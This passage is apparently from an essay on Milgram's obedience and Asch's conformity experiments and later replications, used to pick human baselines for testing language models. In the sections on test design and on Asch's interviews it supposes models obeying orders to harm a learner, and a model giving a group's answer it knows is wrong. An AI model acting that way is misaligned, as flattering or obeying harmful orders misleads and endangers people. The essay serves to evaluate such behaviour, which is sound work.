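In Study 3, run in December 2020, participants still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science but considered it and social science equally important. Birney and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then. This is reasonable, but they had not asked about importance in the first two studies, so they can't show that opinions had changed.

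Study 4 dropped the two descriptions and asked 306 people how scientific the study had seemed. Birney and colleagues had argued that if the pandemic explained the earlier failure, people who found the study more scientific should still have gone further. The correlation between how scientific people found the study and how far they went was .01. Birney and colleagues did find *indirect effects*, meaning that people who thought the study more scientific were also happier to have taken part and trusted the researchers more, and that people with these attitudes completed more pictures. But participants answered these questions after finishing or quitting, so quitting may have made them think less of the study.

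Together, the four studies only weakly support the idea that a more prestigious science produces more obedience. Birney and colleagues also cite the lower rate in Bridgeport, but it was hardly lower than the rate at Yale with the same script. Neuroscience and social science are both respectable university subjects, so a stronger test would compare causes that differ much more, such as a cure for a disease and an advertising campaign.

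### Participants' explanations and the dispute over them

Hollander and Turowetz studied interviews with 91 participants, 46 of whom had obeyed. Just under 60% of these 46 said they had been following instructions, and about one in ten mentioned a contract, according to The Psychologist. Birney and colleagues report that only 11 (24%) said they had continued because the experiment was important. If the 26 obedient men in Condition 1 had answered in the same proportions, about 15 would have mentioned instructions and about six the experiment's importance.

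Hollander and Turowetz concluded that most participants had not continued out of commitment to science. This is a serious problem for engaged followership, which was meant to explain these participants' behavior. Participants also ruined much of the memory experiment by reading questions over the learner's shouts, which is odd if they were devoted to it.

Haslam and Reicher replied in 2018 that the interviews made participants defensive. A man who has to explain why he kept shocking someone will try to show that he did nothing wrong, and he may not think praising science is the best way to do that. They also argued that the trust many participants expressed in the experimenter can itself be a sign of shared identity.

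The first part of the reply is partly convincing. In an article for Hachette Learning, Hollander and Turowetz explain that the interviewer often asked people directly why they had continued. But participants also offered justifications while answering other questions, so the direct question can't explain all of them. Gibson criticizes Hollander and Turowetz more broadly for treating what people said in the interview as a guide to what they had been thinking during the session. That criticism would apply equally to the 24% who mentioned the importance of the experiment and to the happy comments in the archive.

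The argument about trust is weaker. Passengers trust a pilot without feeling that they and the pilot belong to the same group, and a participant could have trusted Yale to keep people safe while thinking the memory study was pointless. If trust always counts as identification, it is hard to imagine an obedient participant who would be evidence against the theory. The word-choosing experiment had a similar difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 7, its participants rated their identification with the researchers at only 3.0 on average, compared with 5.4 for psychological science. Haslam and colleagues answered that the experimenter matters as a representative of science, so people need not identify with him as an individual.

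Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, responded that engaged followership is only one of several explanations of obedience supported by evidence. Their view fits the interviews better than either single theory does. One participant may have handed responsibility to the experimenter, another may have cared about the research, and a third may have felt that accepting the $4 committed him to finishing. A participant's reasons could also have changed as the voltage increased.

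An explanation with several processes can fit almost any result unless it specifies when each process operates. At present, nobody can say what share of the 65% continued for each motive. The interviews roughly indicate which reasons people found acceptable to state, but those may not be the reasons they continued.

### What to vary in a test of a model

A model that goes to the last switch in 65% of runs matches one human result, but a developer learns very little from that figure alone about why the model continued. Suppose one model goes to the last switch in 65% of runs whatever purpose the experimenter gives. Another does so in 65% of runs when the shocks are supposed to help medical research, but in only 10% when the experimenter offers no purpose. Both match Condition 1 if the test includes a scientific purpose. Anyone with the authority to instruct the first model could use it to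 do harm, while the second would be dangerous mainly when someone gave it a convincing false purpose.

Birney and colleagues found that 784 of their 1,282 participants (61%) completed all 30 pictures, and they mention Milgram's 65% for comparison. The similarity is misleading, because choosing rude words for photographs, alone and online, has little in common with shocking a man who is screaming to be let out. The online participants may have finished out of curiosity, for the payment, or because clicking was easy.

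Changing one feature at a time gives more information, because the theories make different predictions.

| Change to the test | Agentic state | Engaged followership |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter gives a firmer order for the same purpose | More obedience, or at least no less | No more obedience, and perhaps less |
| The purpose is worthier but the experimenter's authority is the same | Little change | More obedience |
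| The learner is closer to the teacher | Less obedience, if closeness makes it harder to give up responsibility | Less obedience, because the teacher identifies more with the learner |

The predictions for the agentic state are less certain than the table may suggest. Milgram's theory requires the participant to accept the authority, and a very forceful order could make the experimenter seem less legitimate. On Gibson's view, too, we would expect firmer orders to have little effect, because the situation has already made clear what the authority wants.

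To test the force of the order, the developer should choose the experimenter's sentence at random and use it at the model's first objection. Otherwise, Prod 4 would be used only in runs where the model has already resisted three times. To separate the effect of an order from the effect of a reason, the developer should test a request and an order, each with and without a scientific reason. A fifth version, with a trivial reason such as the time, would show whether the reason has to be worthwhile or any reason is enough. The developer would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in obedience from 50% to 60%.

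Varying the learner's closeness can't show which of the two theories is right, since both can explain why obedience falls as he gets closer. It is still worth doing because, of the three changes, only this one has a reasonable human baseline in Milgram's conditions. A model that obeyed 62% of the time wherever the learner was would match people when he was in another room, but not when he was in the same room (40%) or when they had to hold his hand on the plate (30%). Milgram never varied the force of the order by giving different groups different prods. His nearest comparison for the worth of the purpose is between Yale and Bridgeport, but that changed the setting and kept the same memory study.

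A model could show the same pattern as people across all these versions without sharing their motives. It might have learned from written accounts that people obey less when the victim is close, and reproduce that pattern without anything like identification or a loss of responsibility. Asking the model why it obeyed would not settle the question, for much the same reason that Milgram's interviews did not. A developer can legitimately report which changes raised or lowered the model's obedience, and whether they moved people's obedience in the same direction.

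## Using later repetitions of Milgram

All of Milgram's data come from Connecticut in 1961 and 1962, so a developer who wants to know how people behave now needs later repetitions. Most recent repetitions change the procedure, usually to spare participants the distress that Milgram's teachers went through, so they measure something slightly different from Milgram's 65%.

### Burger's experiment

The best-known modern version is a partial replication carried out in 2006 with 70 adults and reported in *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009). Burger used the heart-trouble script of Milgram's Condition 5 but ended every session at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out and where refusals had clustered in Milgram's conditions. After the learner's protest, the experimenter waited to see whether the teacher would refuse or move on to the next question, then ended the session.

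Among other precautions, Burger rejected volunteers who had heard of Milgram's studies, and screeners used personal interviews and questions about stress to find people who might react badly. Miller reports in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that the screening removed well over half of the original volunteers. Burger also lowered the sample shock from 45 volts to 15, which Elms, Milgram's former research assistant, compares to a slight tickle. Participants also heard several times that they could leave whenever they wanted and keep their $50.

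In the base condition, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on after the protest. In Milgram's Condition 5, 33 of 40 (82.5%) had gone past the same point. The difference is not statistically significant, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the rate had not changed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 31 percentage points below Milgram's rate to about six above it. A researcher would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.5 points.

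The other 30 participants first watched another teacher, who was an actor, quietly refuse to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the participant to take over. Burger expected this example to make refusing easier, but 19 of the 30 (63%) were ready to go on after the learner's protest, a rate not significantly different from that in the base condition. When two fellow teachers rebelled in Milgram's experiment, only four of 40 participants went to the end.

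Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* takes this as a hint that people may now be more compliant than in the 1960s, since the example of others no longer helps them refuse. But the two experiments differed too much to support that conclusion. As Miller points out, Milgram used two rebels and Burger only one, whose refusal was less dramatic and came before the participant had done anything. Milgram's rebels walked out at 150 and 210 volts, when the learner was already protesting. Burger's refused at 90 volts, which may have influenced participants less.

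### Estimating how many would have finished

Nobody in Burger's experiment had the chance to reach 450 volts, so it has no obedience rate in Milgram's sense. It is possible to estimate one from Condition 5, where 33 people went past 150 volts and 26 of them finished:

26 / 33 = 0.79

0.70 × 0.79 = 0.55

In Milgram's experiment, 82.5% of participants continued past 150 volts and 79% of those went to the last switch, which gives his 65%. If 79% of Burger's participants who continued past 150 volts had also gone to the last switch, they would have made up about 55% of his sample, or 22 of the 40. Because this estimate borrows the 79% from Milgram's 1961–62 result, the whole difference between 65% and 55% comes from what people did at 150 volts.

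The estimate assumes that people who get past 150 volts are as likely to finish now as they were in Milgram's experiments. Behavioral Scientist objects that this takes for granted what is in dispute. People today might go a little beyond the first protest but not all the way through the learner's screams and silence. Burger's data can't rule that out, because on their own they are compatible with any obedience rate from zero to 70%.

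The assumption could also make the estimate too low. Of the 33 people who passed 150 volts in Condition 5, seven refused later. Suppose people in 2006 were just as likely to refuse as Milgram's participants, but some refused sooner, so that five of those seven would have stopped at 150 volts. Then 28 people would have gone on, as in Burger's experiment, and 26 of them would have finished, so the obedience rate would still be 65%.

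Even if the assumption holds, chance variation in both samples means the 55% estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 70%. That range includes the 65% of Condition 5 and the 50% of Condition 6, which used the same script. The estimate therefore can't show whether obedience has fallen since the 1960s. Anyone who cites it should call it an estimate and give the calculation.

There is even less reason to apply the 79% to a language model, because nobody has to stop the test early to protect the participant. The developer can run it to the end and count how often the model reaches the last switch. Suppose a model continues after the learner asks to be let out at 150 volts in 90 of 100 runs, but reaches the last switch in only 50. A developer who stopped every run at 150 volts and applied the 79% would estimate 71 completed runs.

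### The objections of Elms and Miller

Elms thinks that Burger's changes probably raised the obedience rate. Burger excluded people who had heard of Milgram's work and people whom the screeners considered too easily upset, and both groups might have been among the most likely to refuse. The weak sample shock may also have suggested that the machine was not very dangerous. Elms therefore suspects that an unscreened group today would be considerably less obedient than Burger's participants if it faced Milgram's exact procedure.

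Excluding people who knew about Milgram's experiment makes later participants more like his own, who could not have read about it. The exclusion is a problem only for estimating how the general public would act now, because the public includes many people who have seen the experiment in a textbook or on television.

It is also uncertain whether knowing about the experiment makes people refuse. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes a test from a 1982 dissertation by Shelton. She had 24 people read a detailed account of Milgram's work and answer questions about it, then asked them to play the experimenter in a similar study. They supervised a teacher who, as the shocks increased, became anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains and pleaded to stop. Both the teacher and the learner were actors, but the participants knew this only about the learner. Although they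 had just read about people obeying a researcher, 22 of the 24 obeyed Shelton and kept ordering the teacher to continue up to 450 volts. Language models' training data also includes accounts of Milgram's work, so in this respect the models are closer to Shelton's participants than to Burger's.

One of Burger's changes, telling participants several times that they could leave, probably reduced obedience because it gave them a ready-made reason to do so. Miller notes that this promise contradicts Prod 4, in which the experimenter tells them that they have no other choice. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so it is unclear whether the 70% is too high or too low.

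The early stop also removed most of the conflict, because most of the teachers' distress came after 150 volts. Both critics consider that distress essential to what Milgram found. Miller suggests that people at the lower voltages may be going along fairly willingly. If so, the 70% would measure a different kind of obedience from Milgram's 65%. Burger did not report how distressed his participants were, so we can't tell from his experiment whether Miller is right.

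Burger, quoted by Miller, wrote that he was "as confident as a psychology researcher can ever be" that the comparison with Milgram was legitimate. Miller finds the idea of stopping at 150 volts convincing but calls a direct comparison "ill advised", and Elms also rejects comparing absolute levels of obedience. The critics are right about the 55%. Their objection is weaker when Burger's 70% is compared with the 82.5% in Condition 5, because both figures count people who went on after the same protest. Readers also need to know that Burger screened participants, gave them a weaker sample shock and promised that they could leave.

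Both critics accept that the procedure is useful for comparisons within one study, where every group goes through the same screening and hears the same promises. Elms suggests using it to vary the situation and to study personality, which Milgram had largely neglected. *Alive and well after all these years* (Burger, 2011) gives an example from transcripts of Burger's sessions. Among participants who stopped early, 66.7% had made at least one remark suggesting they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2% of those who continued. These remarks are better evidence than excuses given in an interview because participants made them during the session. But participants who argued with the experimenter also had more occasion to mention responsibility.

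### Repetitions in other countries

Before ethics rules tightened, researchers could run the experiment to the last switch. Blass collected 14 such studies published up to 1985 in which the learner was out of sight, and added six of Milgram's conditions. Obedience rates ranged from 28% in an Australian study to 91% in an American one with 57 women. He found no trend over time, with a rank correlation of .002 between year and obedience rate.

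With only 20 results, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.4 and .4, and the series ended four decades ago, so this finding doesn't prove that obedience is stable, although it is often cited as proof. Obedience rates in the American studies alone ranged from 30% to 91%, which shows how much the details of each study mattered.

Behavioral Scientist gives an average obedience rate of 60.94% for American studies and 65.94% for studies in other countries, a difference that is not significant. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges cites the same averages and lists rates for single countries, such as 42% for India and about 50% for Spain. Blass's notes on the studies show why these single-country rates don't work as national baselines.

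| Country | Participants | Went to the end | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (1974) | 50 | 28% | The orders came through an actor who posed as another participant |
| South Africa (1969) | 16 | 87.5% | Students ran it for a course, with a 19-year-old woman as experimenter |
| Jordan (1977) | 96 | 73% | The participants were children aged 6 to 16 |
| Spain (1981) | 24 | at least 50% | The rate had to be read off a graph |
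| Austria (1985) | 56 | 80% | "Ultrasound waves" replaced the electric shocks |

The gap between South Africa and Australia could reflect the two countries, the two scripts or the small South African group, and there is no way to tell which. This table does not give developers a reliable baseline for Austrian or Jordanian users.

The comparison of men and women is more reliable, because most researchers tested both under the same conditions. Eight of the nine studies Blass found showed no significant difference. In the exception, an Australian study, 40% of the men and 16% of the women continued to the final shock. Burger found no difference in 2006 either. Leaving out women therefore probably doesn't make a baseline from Milgram's male teachers misleading.

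### A full-length version on French television

In *The prescriptive power of the television host*, Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012) continued the procedure past 150 volts. They argued that the willingness to harm someone makes the act immoral, however strong the shock. They worked with a television production company to stage a game show in a real studio, with an audience of about 100 people. The 76 participants came from the Paris area and received 40 euros. They believed they were testing a pilot episode in which nobody could win money.

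The host, a weather presenter on national television, took the experimenter's place. The participant read 27 questions to a contestant, an actor in a closed chamber. For each wrong answer, the participant gave him a shock, rising from 20 to 460 volts in steps of 20. The host could use five prods. The first four resembled Milgram's, and in the fifth she appealed to the audience, which called for the game to go on.

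| Condition | Went to 460 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Participants expected the show to be broadcast | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| An assistant ran on stage and called the game immoral | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| The host left after 80 volts | 2 of 7 (29%) |

Beauvois and colleagues compared their standard condition with Milgram's Condition 2, where the rate was 62.5%, and found no significant difference (p = .08). The Wilson interval for the French rate of 26 in 32 runs from 65% to 91%, so it may well have been higher than Milgram's. The French result is the most recent evidence here that a majority of people will continue to the last switch, and unlike the 55%, it was observed.

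Behavioral Scientist wrongly describes the props, instructions and script as identical to Milgram's. In the French game, the two players won together if they got through all the questions, so a participant who stopped made the contestant lose. Milgram's teachers had no such reason to think they were continuing partly for the learner's sake. Milgram's learner was also silent from 345 volts to the end, whereas the French contestant fell silent only after 420 volts, with two switches left, so participants troubled by silence had much less of it to sit through.

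The assistant who objected seems to have made little difference, but she did not take part in the game, and the host dismissed her objection. Milgram's two rebels were in the same position as the participant, and they stopped. The condition in which the host left the studio was not part of the original plan. It had only seven participants, so its interval runs from 8% to 64%, which is too wide to conclude much.

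The French participants showed the conflict that is missing from Burger's report. Seventy percent laughed openly when the contestant first complained, 17% tried to give away the right answer by their tone of voice, and many later talked over his screams. People who refused tended to do so late. The average number of shocks implies that those who stopped in the standard condition did so after about 13 shocks, or 260 volts. If the researchers had ended the game at 150 or 160 volts, they would probably have counted several of these people as obedient.

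The late refusals are another reason to be cautious about the 79%. The share of people who finish after passing 150 volts depends on what happens after that point, and the French script was different there.

### Ten shocks instead of thirty

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, used Burger's procedure in Poland with 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69. The participants had ten buttons, and 90% pressed the last one. That button corresponds to Milgram's tenth switch, at 150 volts, so the closer comparison is again with the 82.5% who went past that switch in Condition 5, rather than the 65% who went on to the last switch. The match is still not exact, because pressing the tenth button is not the same as going on after it. A press release from the psychologists' society SPSP calls the Polish result similarly high to Milgram's, and readers will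 naturally compare it with the 65%.

The number of buttons may matter too. In Burger's experiment, the participant sat in front of all 30 switches and could see that stronger shocks were to come, while a person who presses the last of ten buttons knows that the shocks get no stronger. Accounts also differ on how strong the last shock was supposed to be. Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*, says the last button was labelled 450 volts, but Behavioral Scientist criticizes the study for using lower shocks than Milgram's. Anyone who uses the 90% in a comparison should check the label first.

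Only eight people refused, so we can learn little from the experiment about why people refuse. Three times as many refused when the learner was a woman as when the learner was a man, but the counts were only six and two.

A related experiment supports Miller's suspicion that little conflict arises in the first ten shocks. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017), 35 of 40 people pressed all ten buttons, and the experimenter had to say "Please continue" to at most four of those 35. Expecting to swap places with the learner afterwards made no detectable difference. Of the 20 participants who expected to swap, 18 pressed every button, compared with 17 of 20 in the ordinary version. When nearly everyone obeys, an experiment can't show much of an increase in obedience, and with 20 people in each group it can detect only a large decrease.

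*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) describes an even milder version of the procedure, with ten shocks and without the learner's final cry to be released. This is kinder to the participants, but it removes the event that made 150 volts informative. A person who presses the tenth button has not yet overridden anyone's demand to be let out, so the 79% can't be applied to the result.

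### Experiments with real shocks

*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a method that uses no deception. Two volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim". The experimenter orders the agent to give the victim a real, mildly painful shock, and the agent can obey or refuse each time. This removes the main uncertainty about Milgram's participants, which is whether they believed the shocks were real. It also goes further than the study by Slater and colleagues, whose participants knew the learner was virtual.

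The orders do not escalate. *When the brain says “No!”* (2024) used this method in a brain scanner. Each run contained 80 orders to give a shock and 40 orders not to, randomly mixed. Agents earned €0.05 for every shock they gave, so someone who obeyed every order made €4 a run.

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) measures the share of orders refused and has no equivalent of the last switch on Milgram's shock generator. All 53 officer cadets refused to give a shock at least once. Sixty-two percent refused in at least 10% of the trials in one run and 66% in the other, compared with 75% and 71% of civilians in earlier work. A cadet who refused eight of 80 orders would count as disobedient by the 10% threshold, although he carried out the other 72. Milgram's teachers could not refuse some shocks and give the rest, because their only way to refuse for good was to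 end the session.

People who only pass on an order can also refuse. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), participants relayed an average of 24.63 of 30 orders to shock someone (82%), and 12 of the 40 participants reported deliberately disobeying on some trials. Neither figure can be used as an obedience rate like Milgram's 65%.

These experiments may suit some AI tests better than Milgram's do. If a developer gives a model many separate orders to do something mildly harmful and counts how often it refuses, the closest human measure is the share of orders that people refuse in these experiments. That share is a poor baseline for serious harm, though. The victim has agreed to mild shocks and also takes a turn at giving them, so the person giving them has much less reason to refuse than someone who hears a stranger scream about his heart.

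### When a modern figure is the better baseline

Burger's 70% is the best available figure for a test that ends when the learner first asks to be let out, if the model is told it may stop at any time. If the model isn't told this, Milgram's 82.5% comes from conditions closer to the test. It would be sensible to report both figures, because the two groups of participants were also screened differently and tested in different periods. The choice of figure can also change the result, since a model that continues in 75% of runs would be above Burger's figure and below Milgram's.

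The 1961–62 data remain the better choice for a test that uses Milgram's script and runs to the last switch. They include observed results for the whole series of shocks and for conditions that no modern researcher has repeated, such as the teacher holding the learner's hand on the plate. Replacing the 65% with the estimated 55% would make the baseline look newer, but that estimate assumes that 79% of the people who passed 150 volts would finish, as they did in Milgram's experiment.

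Developers have few recent figures to compare with a full-length test. The French figure of 81% fits a test in which the person giving orders is not a scientist and stopping spoils a shared goal, but it comes from 32 people in a television studio. For a test with a laboratory script, Milgram's figure is a better choice, reported with its date.

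## Choosing what to count in Asch's data

Each of Milgram's teachers produced one main result, the switch at which he stopped. Asch's students each gave 12 answers on critical trials and could follow the group on any number of them, so their results can be summarized in more ways. A report on the same 123 students could say that three quarters of them conformed at least once, or that almost two thirds of their answers were independent.

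### The full distribution of errors

The middle column below comes from Asch's 1956 report. For comparison, the right-hand column shows the numbers we would expect if every student had the same 36.7% chance of a wrong answer on every critical trial.

| Wrong answers out of 12 | Students | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 |
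| 5 | 7 | 26 |
| 6 | 7 | 18 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 13 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 |

The students gave 1,476 answers, of which 542 (36.7%) were wrong. Asch's figure of 36.8% probably comes from dividing the rounded average of 4.41 errors by 12. A researcher could also use several other figures from the same data as a human baseline.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
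| Wrong answers on critical trials | 542 of 1,476 (36.7%) |
| Students who never gave a wrong answer | 29 of 123 (23.6%) |
| Students who gave at least one wrong answer | 94 of 123 (76.4%) |
| Students who were wrong on more than half of the trials | 39 of 123 (31.7%) |
| Students who were wrong on every trial | 6 of 123 (4.9%) |
| Wrong answers by the 37 students who judged alone | 3 of 444 (0.7%) |

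"Three quarters conformed" is the share of students who gave at least one wrong answer, so a student counts as a conformist even if he contradicted the group on the other 11 trials. If we instead called a student independent for giving at least one right answer, 95% would be independent. "Almost two thirds" is a share of answers, so each student's 12 decisions have equal weight.

Two different figures in Asch's data are both about a third, and they are close only by coincidence. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, correctly reports that a third of the participants (39 of 123) conformed more than half the time. The other figure is the share of answers that were wrong.

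Some retellings misreport the 1956 data in ways that make the students look more independent than they were. Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists*, a blog post that defends the students' independence, states that 75% of them agreed with the group less than 25% of the time. The actual share was 38% (47 of the 123 students agreed on fewer than three of the 12 trials), and it rises only to 52% if those who agreed on exactly three are included. In *The line between conformity and resistance*, Jetten and Hornsey (2014) report that almost 11% went along ten times or more, but it was 16 students, or 13%.

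### Where 32% and 37% come from

The 32% comes from *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), which reported that 68% of the answers on critical trials were correct and that 26% of the participants were never influenced. The 36.8% appeared in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), a Scientific American article about the 123 students, and again in the full report a year later.

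Writers sometimes mix the 1951 and 1956 figures. Hodges (2014), in *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, cites the 1956 report but gives 26% as the share who never conformed, which is the 1951 figure. The mistake is small, but the choice of year can change how a model compares with people. A model that followed the majority on 35% of trials would be more conformist than people by the 1951 rate and less conformist by the 1956 rate.

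The gap between 32% and 37% is well within the uncertainty of the later figure, although a careless calculation hides this. If all 1,476 answers were independent of each other, the 95% interval would run from 34.3% to 39.2% and would exclude 32%. But each student gave 12 of those answers, and students who were wrong once tended to be wrong again. The calculation should therefore start from the 123 individual totals, which have a standard deviation of 3.84 errors:

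4.41 ± 1.96 × 3.84/√123 = 3.73 to 5.09 errors out of 12

That is 31% to 42% of the trials. The 1956 figure is the better baseline, mainly because Asch published the whole distribution behind it. Someone who prefers 32% should cite the 1951 report and take the other figures from there too.

### Steady independents and frequent yielders

The average of 4.41 errors does not describe a typical student, since only 13 students gave in on four or five trials. Only 24 made between four and seven errors, compared with the 81 expected if every student had been equally likely to give in on each trial. Many more than expected never gave in (29) or gave in eight times or more (35).

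The split also shows up within the session. Asch showed the same nine comparisons twice, and most students behaved similarly in both halves. If we group students by whether they made up to two errors or three to six in each half, 101 of the 123 were in the same group both times. Students with no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 in the second, while those who had followed the majority on all six trials averaged 5.7.

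Asch gave two explanations for this and admitted that he couldn't tell from his data which was right. Some people may be more independent than others in any situation. Or a student may have reacted to the first disagreement one way by chance, then kept reacting that way because he had committed himself. To find out, one would have to observe the same people in several situations.

A developer who reports only an average will miss this kind of difference in a model. Two models could each follow the majority on 37% of trials, one by giving in on four or five of the 12 trials in almost every run, and the other by giving in on all 12 in 37 runs out of 100 and on none in the other 63. Both would match Asch's average, but neither would behave like his students. To show this, the developer could report the share of runs with no wrong answers and the share with eight or more, next to the human figures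 of 24% and 28%.

### The number of trials and the counting rule

The share of people who conform at least once depends on how many chances they get. Of Asch's students, 17% had given at least one wrong answer after the first critical trial, 44% after two, 64% after four, 71% after six and 76% after all 12. A model that answers six questions should be compared with the 71%, and Asch's data has no comparable figure for a model that answers 50.

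A test with a single question has a different problem, because the error rate varied a lot between trials. It ranged from 17.1% on the first critical trial to 54.5% on the fourth, so most of the students followed the group on that one trial. The length of the line to be matched seems to have mattered. Students were wrong 28% of the time when it was 3 inches long, 35% at 5 inches and 48% at 8 inches. Asch warns that he varied several things at once, so the length may not be the cause.

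Timing also mattered on some trials. The first critical comparison produced 21 errors, and the identical comparison produced 43 when it was repeated as the seventh. Asch suggests that the students were unprepared the first time and may have taken the disagreement for a passing misunderstanding. Over the whole series, though, the average number of errors rose only slightly, from 2.11 in the first half to 2.29 in the second.

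The conformity rate also depends on which wrong answers count as following the majority. On half of the critical trials, the group chose the worst of the three lines, which left students a less extreme wrong answer. Students gave that answer 50 times. Asch included these answers in his 36.8% because they were compromises. In 49 of the 50 cases, the student's line was between the correct length and the majority's, and people who judged alone almost never made such errors. If we count only answers identical to the majority's, the rate falls to 492 of 1,476, or 33.3%.

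Many AI tests use multiple-choice questions whose options have no order, so a wrong answer that differs from the majority's can't be a compromise in this sense. Developers should therefore use 33.3% if they count only exact agreement with the group, or 36.7% if they count every wrong answer.

### Differences among the three colleges

The average also combines three colleges.

| College | Students | Wrong answers | Never wrong | Wrong eight times or more |
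|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private college | 70 | 33.4% | 17 (24%) | 17 (24%) |
| Large city college | 25 | 43.0% | 5 (20%) | 9 (36%) |
| State teachers college | 28 | 39.3% | 7 (25%) | 9 (32%) |

Asch treated the students as one population because the differences in average errors were not significant. But with only 25 students at the city college, he could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% interval for the gap between the city and private colleges runs from about 5 percentage points in the city college's favor to 24 points in the private college's favor.

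Students at the private college also sat among friends and acquaintances much more often than students at the other two colleges. Asch thought they might have found it harder to disagree with people they would have to face afterwards, and he had the impression that they felt the conflict most strongly. If he was right, then among strangers they might have been clearly more independent than the other students. All three colleges had both people who never gave in and people who nearly always did, so this split doesn't come from combining their results.

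### What Asch wanted to explain and what students told him

Asch wanted to state some of the conditions responsible for "independence and failure of independence", not to show that people conform. He complained that earlier theories had treated submission as the model for all social influence. In the older experiments he had in mind, people changed their stated opinions on literature or art after hearing what a majority or an expert thought. Asch suspected that some of them were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. He had people judge line lengths so that the group would be contradicting a plain fact.

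Asch interviewed the students and found several reasons for both kinds of behavior, which he summarized in the 1955 article. Some independent students were confident in their judgement, or began to doubt it but regained their confidence. Others came to believe that the majority was right but disagreed anyway, because they felt obliged to report what they saw. So a student who gave a correct answer didn't always believe it was right.

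Among the students who yielded most, some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Some went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement with the group as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Many suspected that the rest of the group was following the first speaker like sheep or had fallen for an optical illusion, but they gave the group's answer anyway. Jetten and Hornsey add that many students didn't think the majority was right but didn't want to look foolish or be the odd one out.

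Psychologists call it *informational influence* when someone follows a group because he takes its answers as evidence, and *normative influence* when he follows it to avoid disapproval. Hodges and Geyer, in a 2006 paper quoted by Cognition and Culture, cite a review in which Allen concluded that the students' perception of the lines hardly ever changed, and that many had been certain the group was wrong. This suggests that normative influence was more common. But informational influence could also affect a student who saw the lines correctly, if he concluded that so many people were unlikely to be mistaken.

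The interviews have the same weakness as those with Milgram's participants, because students who had just given several absurd answers had to explain them. Asch also found that all the yielding students underestimated how often they had conformed, which is a direct sign that their memory or candor failed. Experiments in which people answer privately separate the two influences better.

A language model that gives the group's answer because it has become less sure may be treating the group as evidence, which is sensible when the question is hard. It is more worrying if the model still identifies the right answer when asked separately but gives the group's answer in front of the group, because it is then telling people what they want to hear. Asch's 36.7% includes both kinds of wrong answer, in unknown proportions.

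### The complaint about textbooks

In 1990, the psychologists Ronald Friend, Yvonne Rafferty and Dana Bramel published a survey of how textbooks described Asch's work. Harford (2015) reports in *The truth about our norm core* that the books typically emphasized conformity, and that Friend found the emphasis stronger than ever when he later updated the survey.

Richard Griggs reached a similar conclusion in 2015 after checking 20 recent introductory psychology textbooks. His counts appear in Jarrett (2015), *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*.

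| What the textbook reported | Books out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The share of answers that followed the majority | 14 |
| The share of answers that went against it | 1 |
| The share of students who conformed at least once | 16 |
| The share of students who resisted at least once | 0 |
| Any study criticizing the usual interpretation | 3 |
| What the students said in interviews | 1 |

Griggs then looked at social psychology textbooks and found much the same.

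The first two rows are weak evidence of bias. A reader who learns that 37% of the answers followed the majority can work out that 63% didn't, and it is normal to report the behavior that an experiment was able to change. The next two are stronger evidence. A reader told only that three quarters of the students conformed at least once can't work out that 95% also resisted at least once, and is likely to picture three quarters of them going along with the group throughout. The missing interviews also matter, because without them readers can't tell students who believed the group from students who went along without believing it.

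AI researchers who take their baseline from a textbook will probably find the 37% or the 75%, but they are unlikely to find the share who never gave in or the spread between individuals.

### Why the pessimistic reading has lasted

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, thinks that the treatment of Asch is part of a wider pattern in which social psychology presents people as obedient, cruel, biased or easily led. Lönnqvist argues that other famous studies were staged or selectively reported to support a bleak conclusion. The criticism in Asch's case is milder, and is only that the 32% of answers that were wrong have been emphasized over the 68% that were right.

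The explanation has two parts. First, journals and the media reward dramatic, morally charged findings, which gives pessimistic results an early advantage. Second, these results last because, if ordinary people are biased or weak-willed, organizations have a reason to pay for training, supervision and expert advice, and psychologists have a reason to supply them. It is much harder to build a training course around a finding that people mostly trust their own judgement. Lönnqvist points out that no one has to intend this.

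Lönnqvist also counted how many pages in three widely used textbooks were on negative topics (conformity, stereotyping, prejudice, discrimination and aggression) and how many were on helping and cooperation. Between 77% and 80% of these pages were on the negative topics.

These counts fit the theory but give it little support. Counting conformity as a negative topic assumes the reading that is in dispute, since a chapter on conformity could spend many pages on people who resisted. Textbooks might also give more space to prejudice and aggression because they do more damage and readers want to know how to prevent them. Lönnqvist describes the second part of the explanation as an interpretation, and it can't be tested with page counts. A better test would be whether bleak findings that are useless for training and supervision disappear from textbooks sooner than equally bleak ones that are useful.

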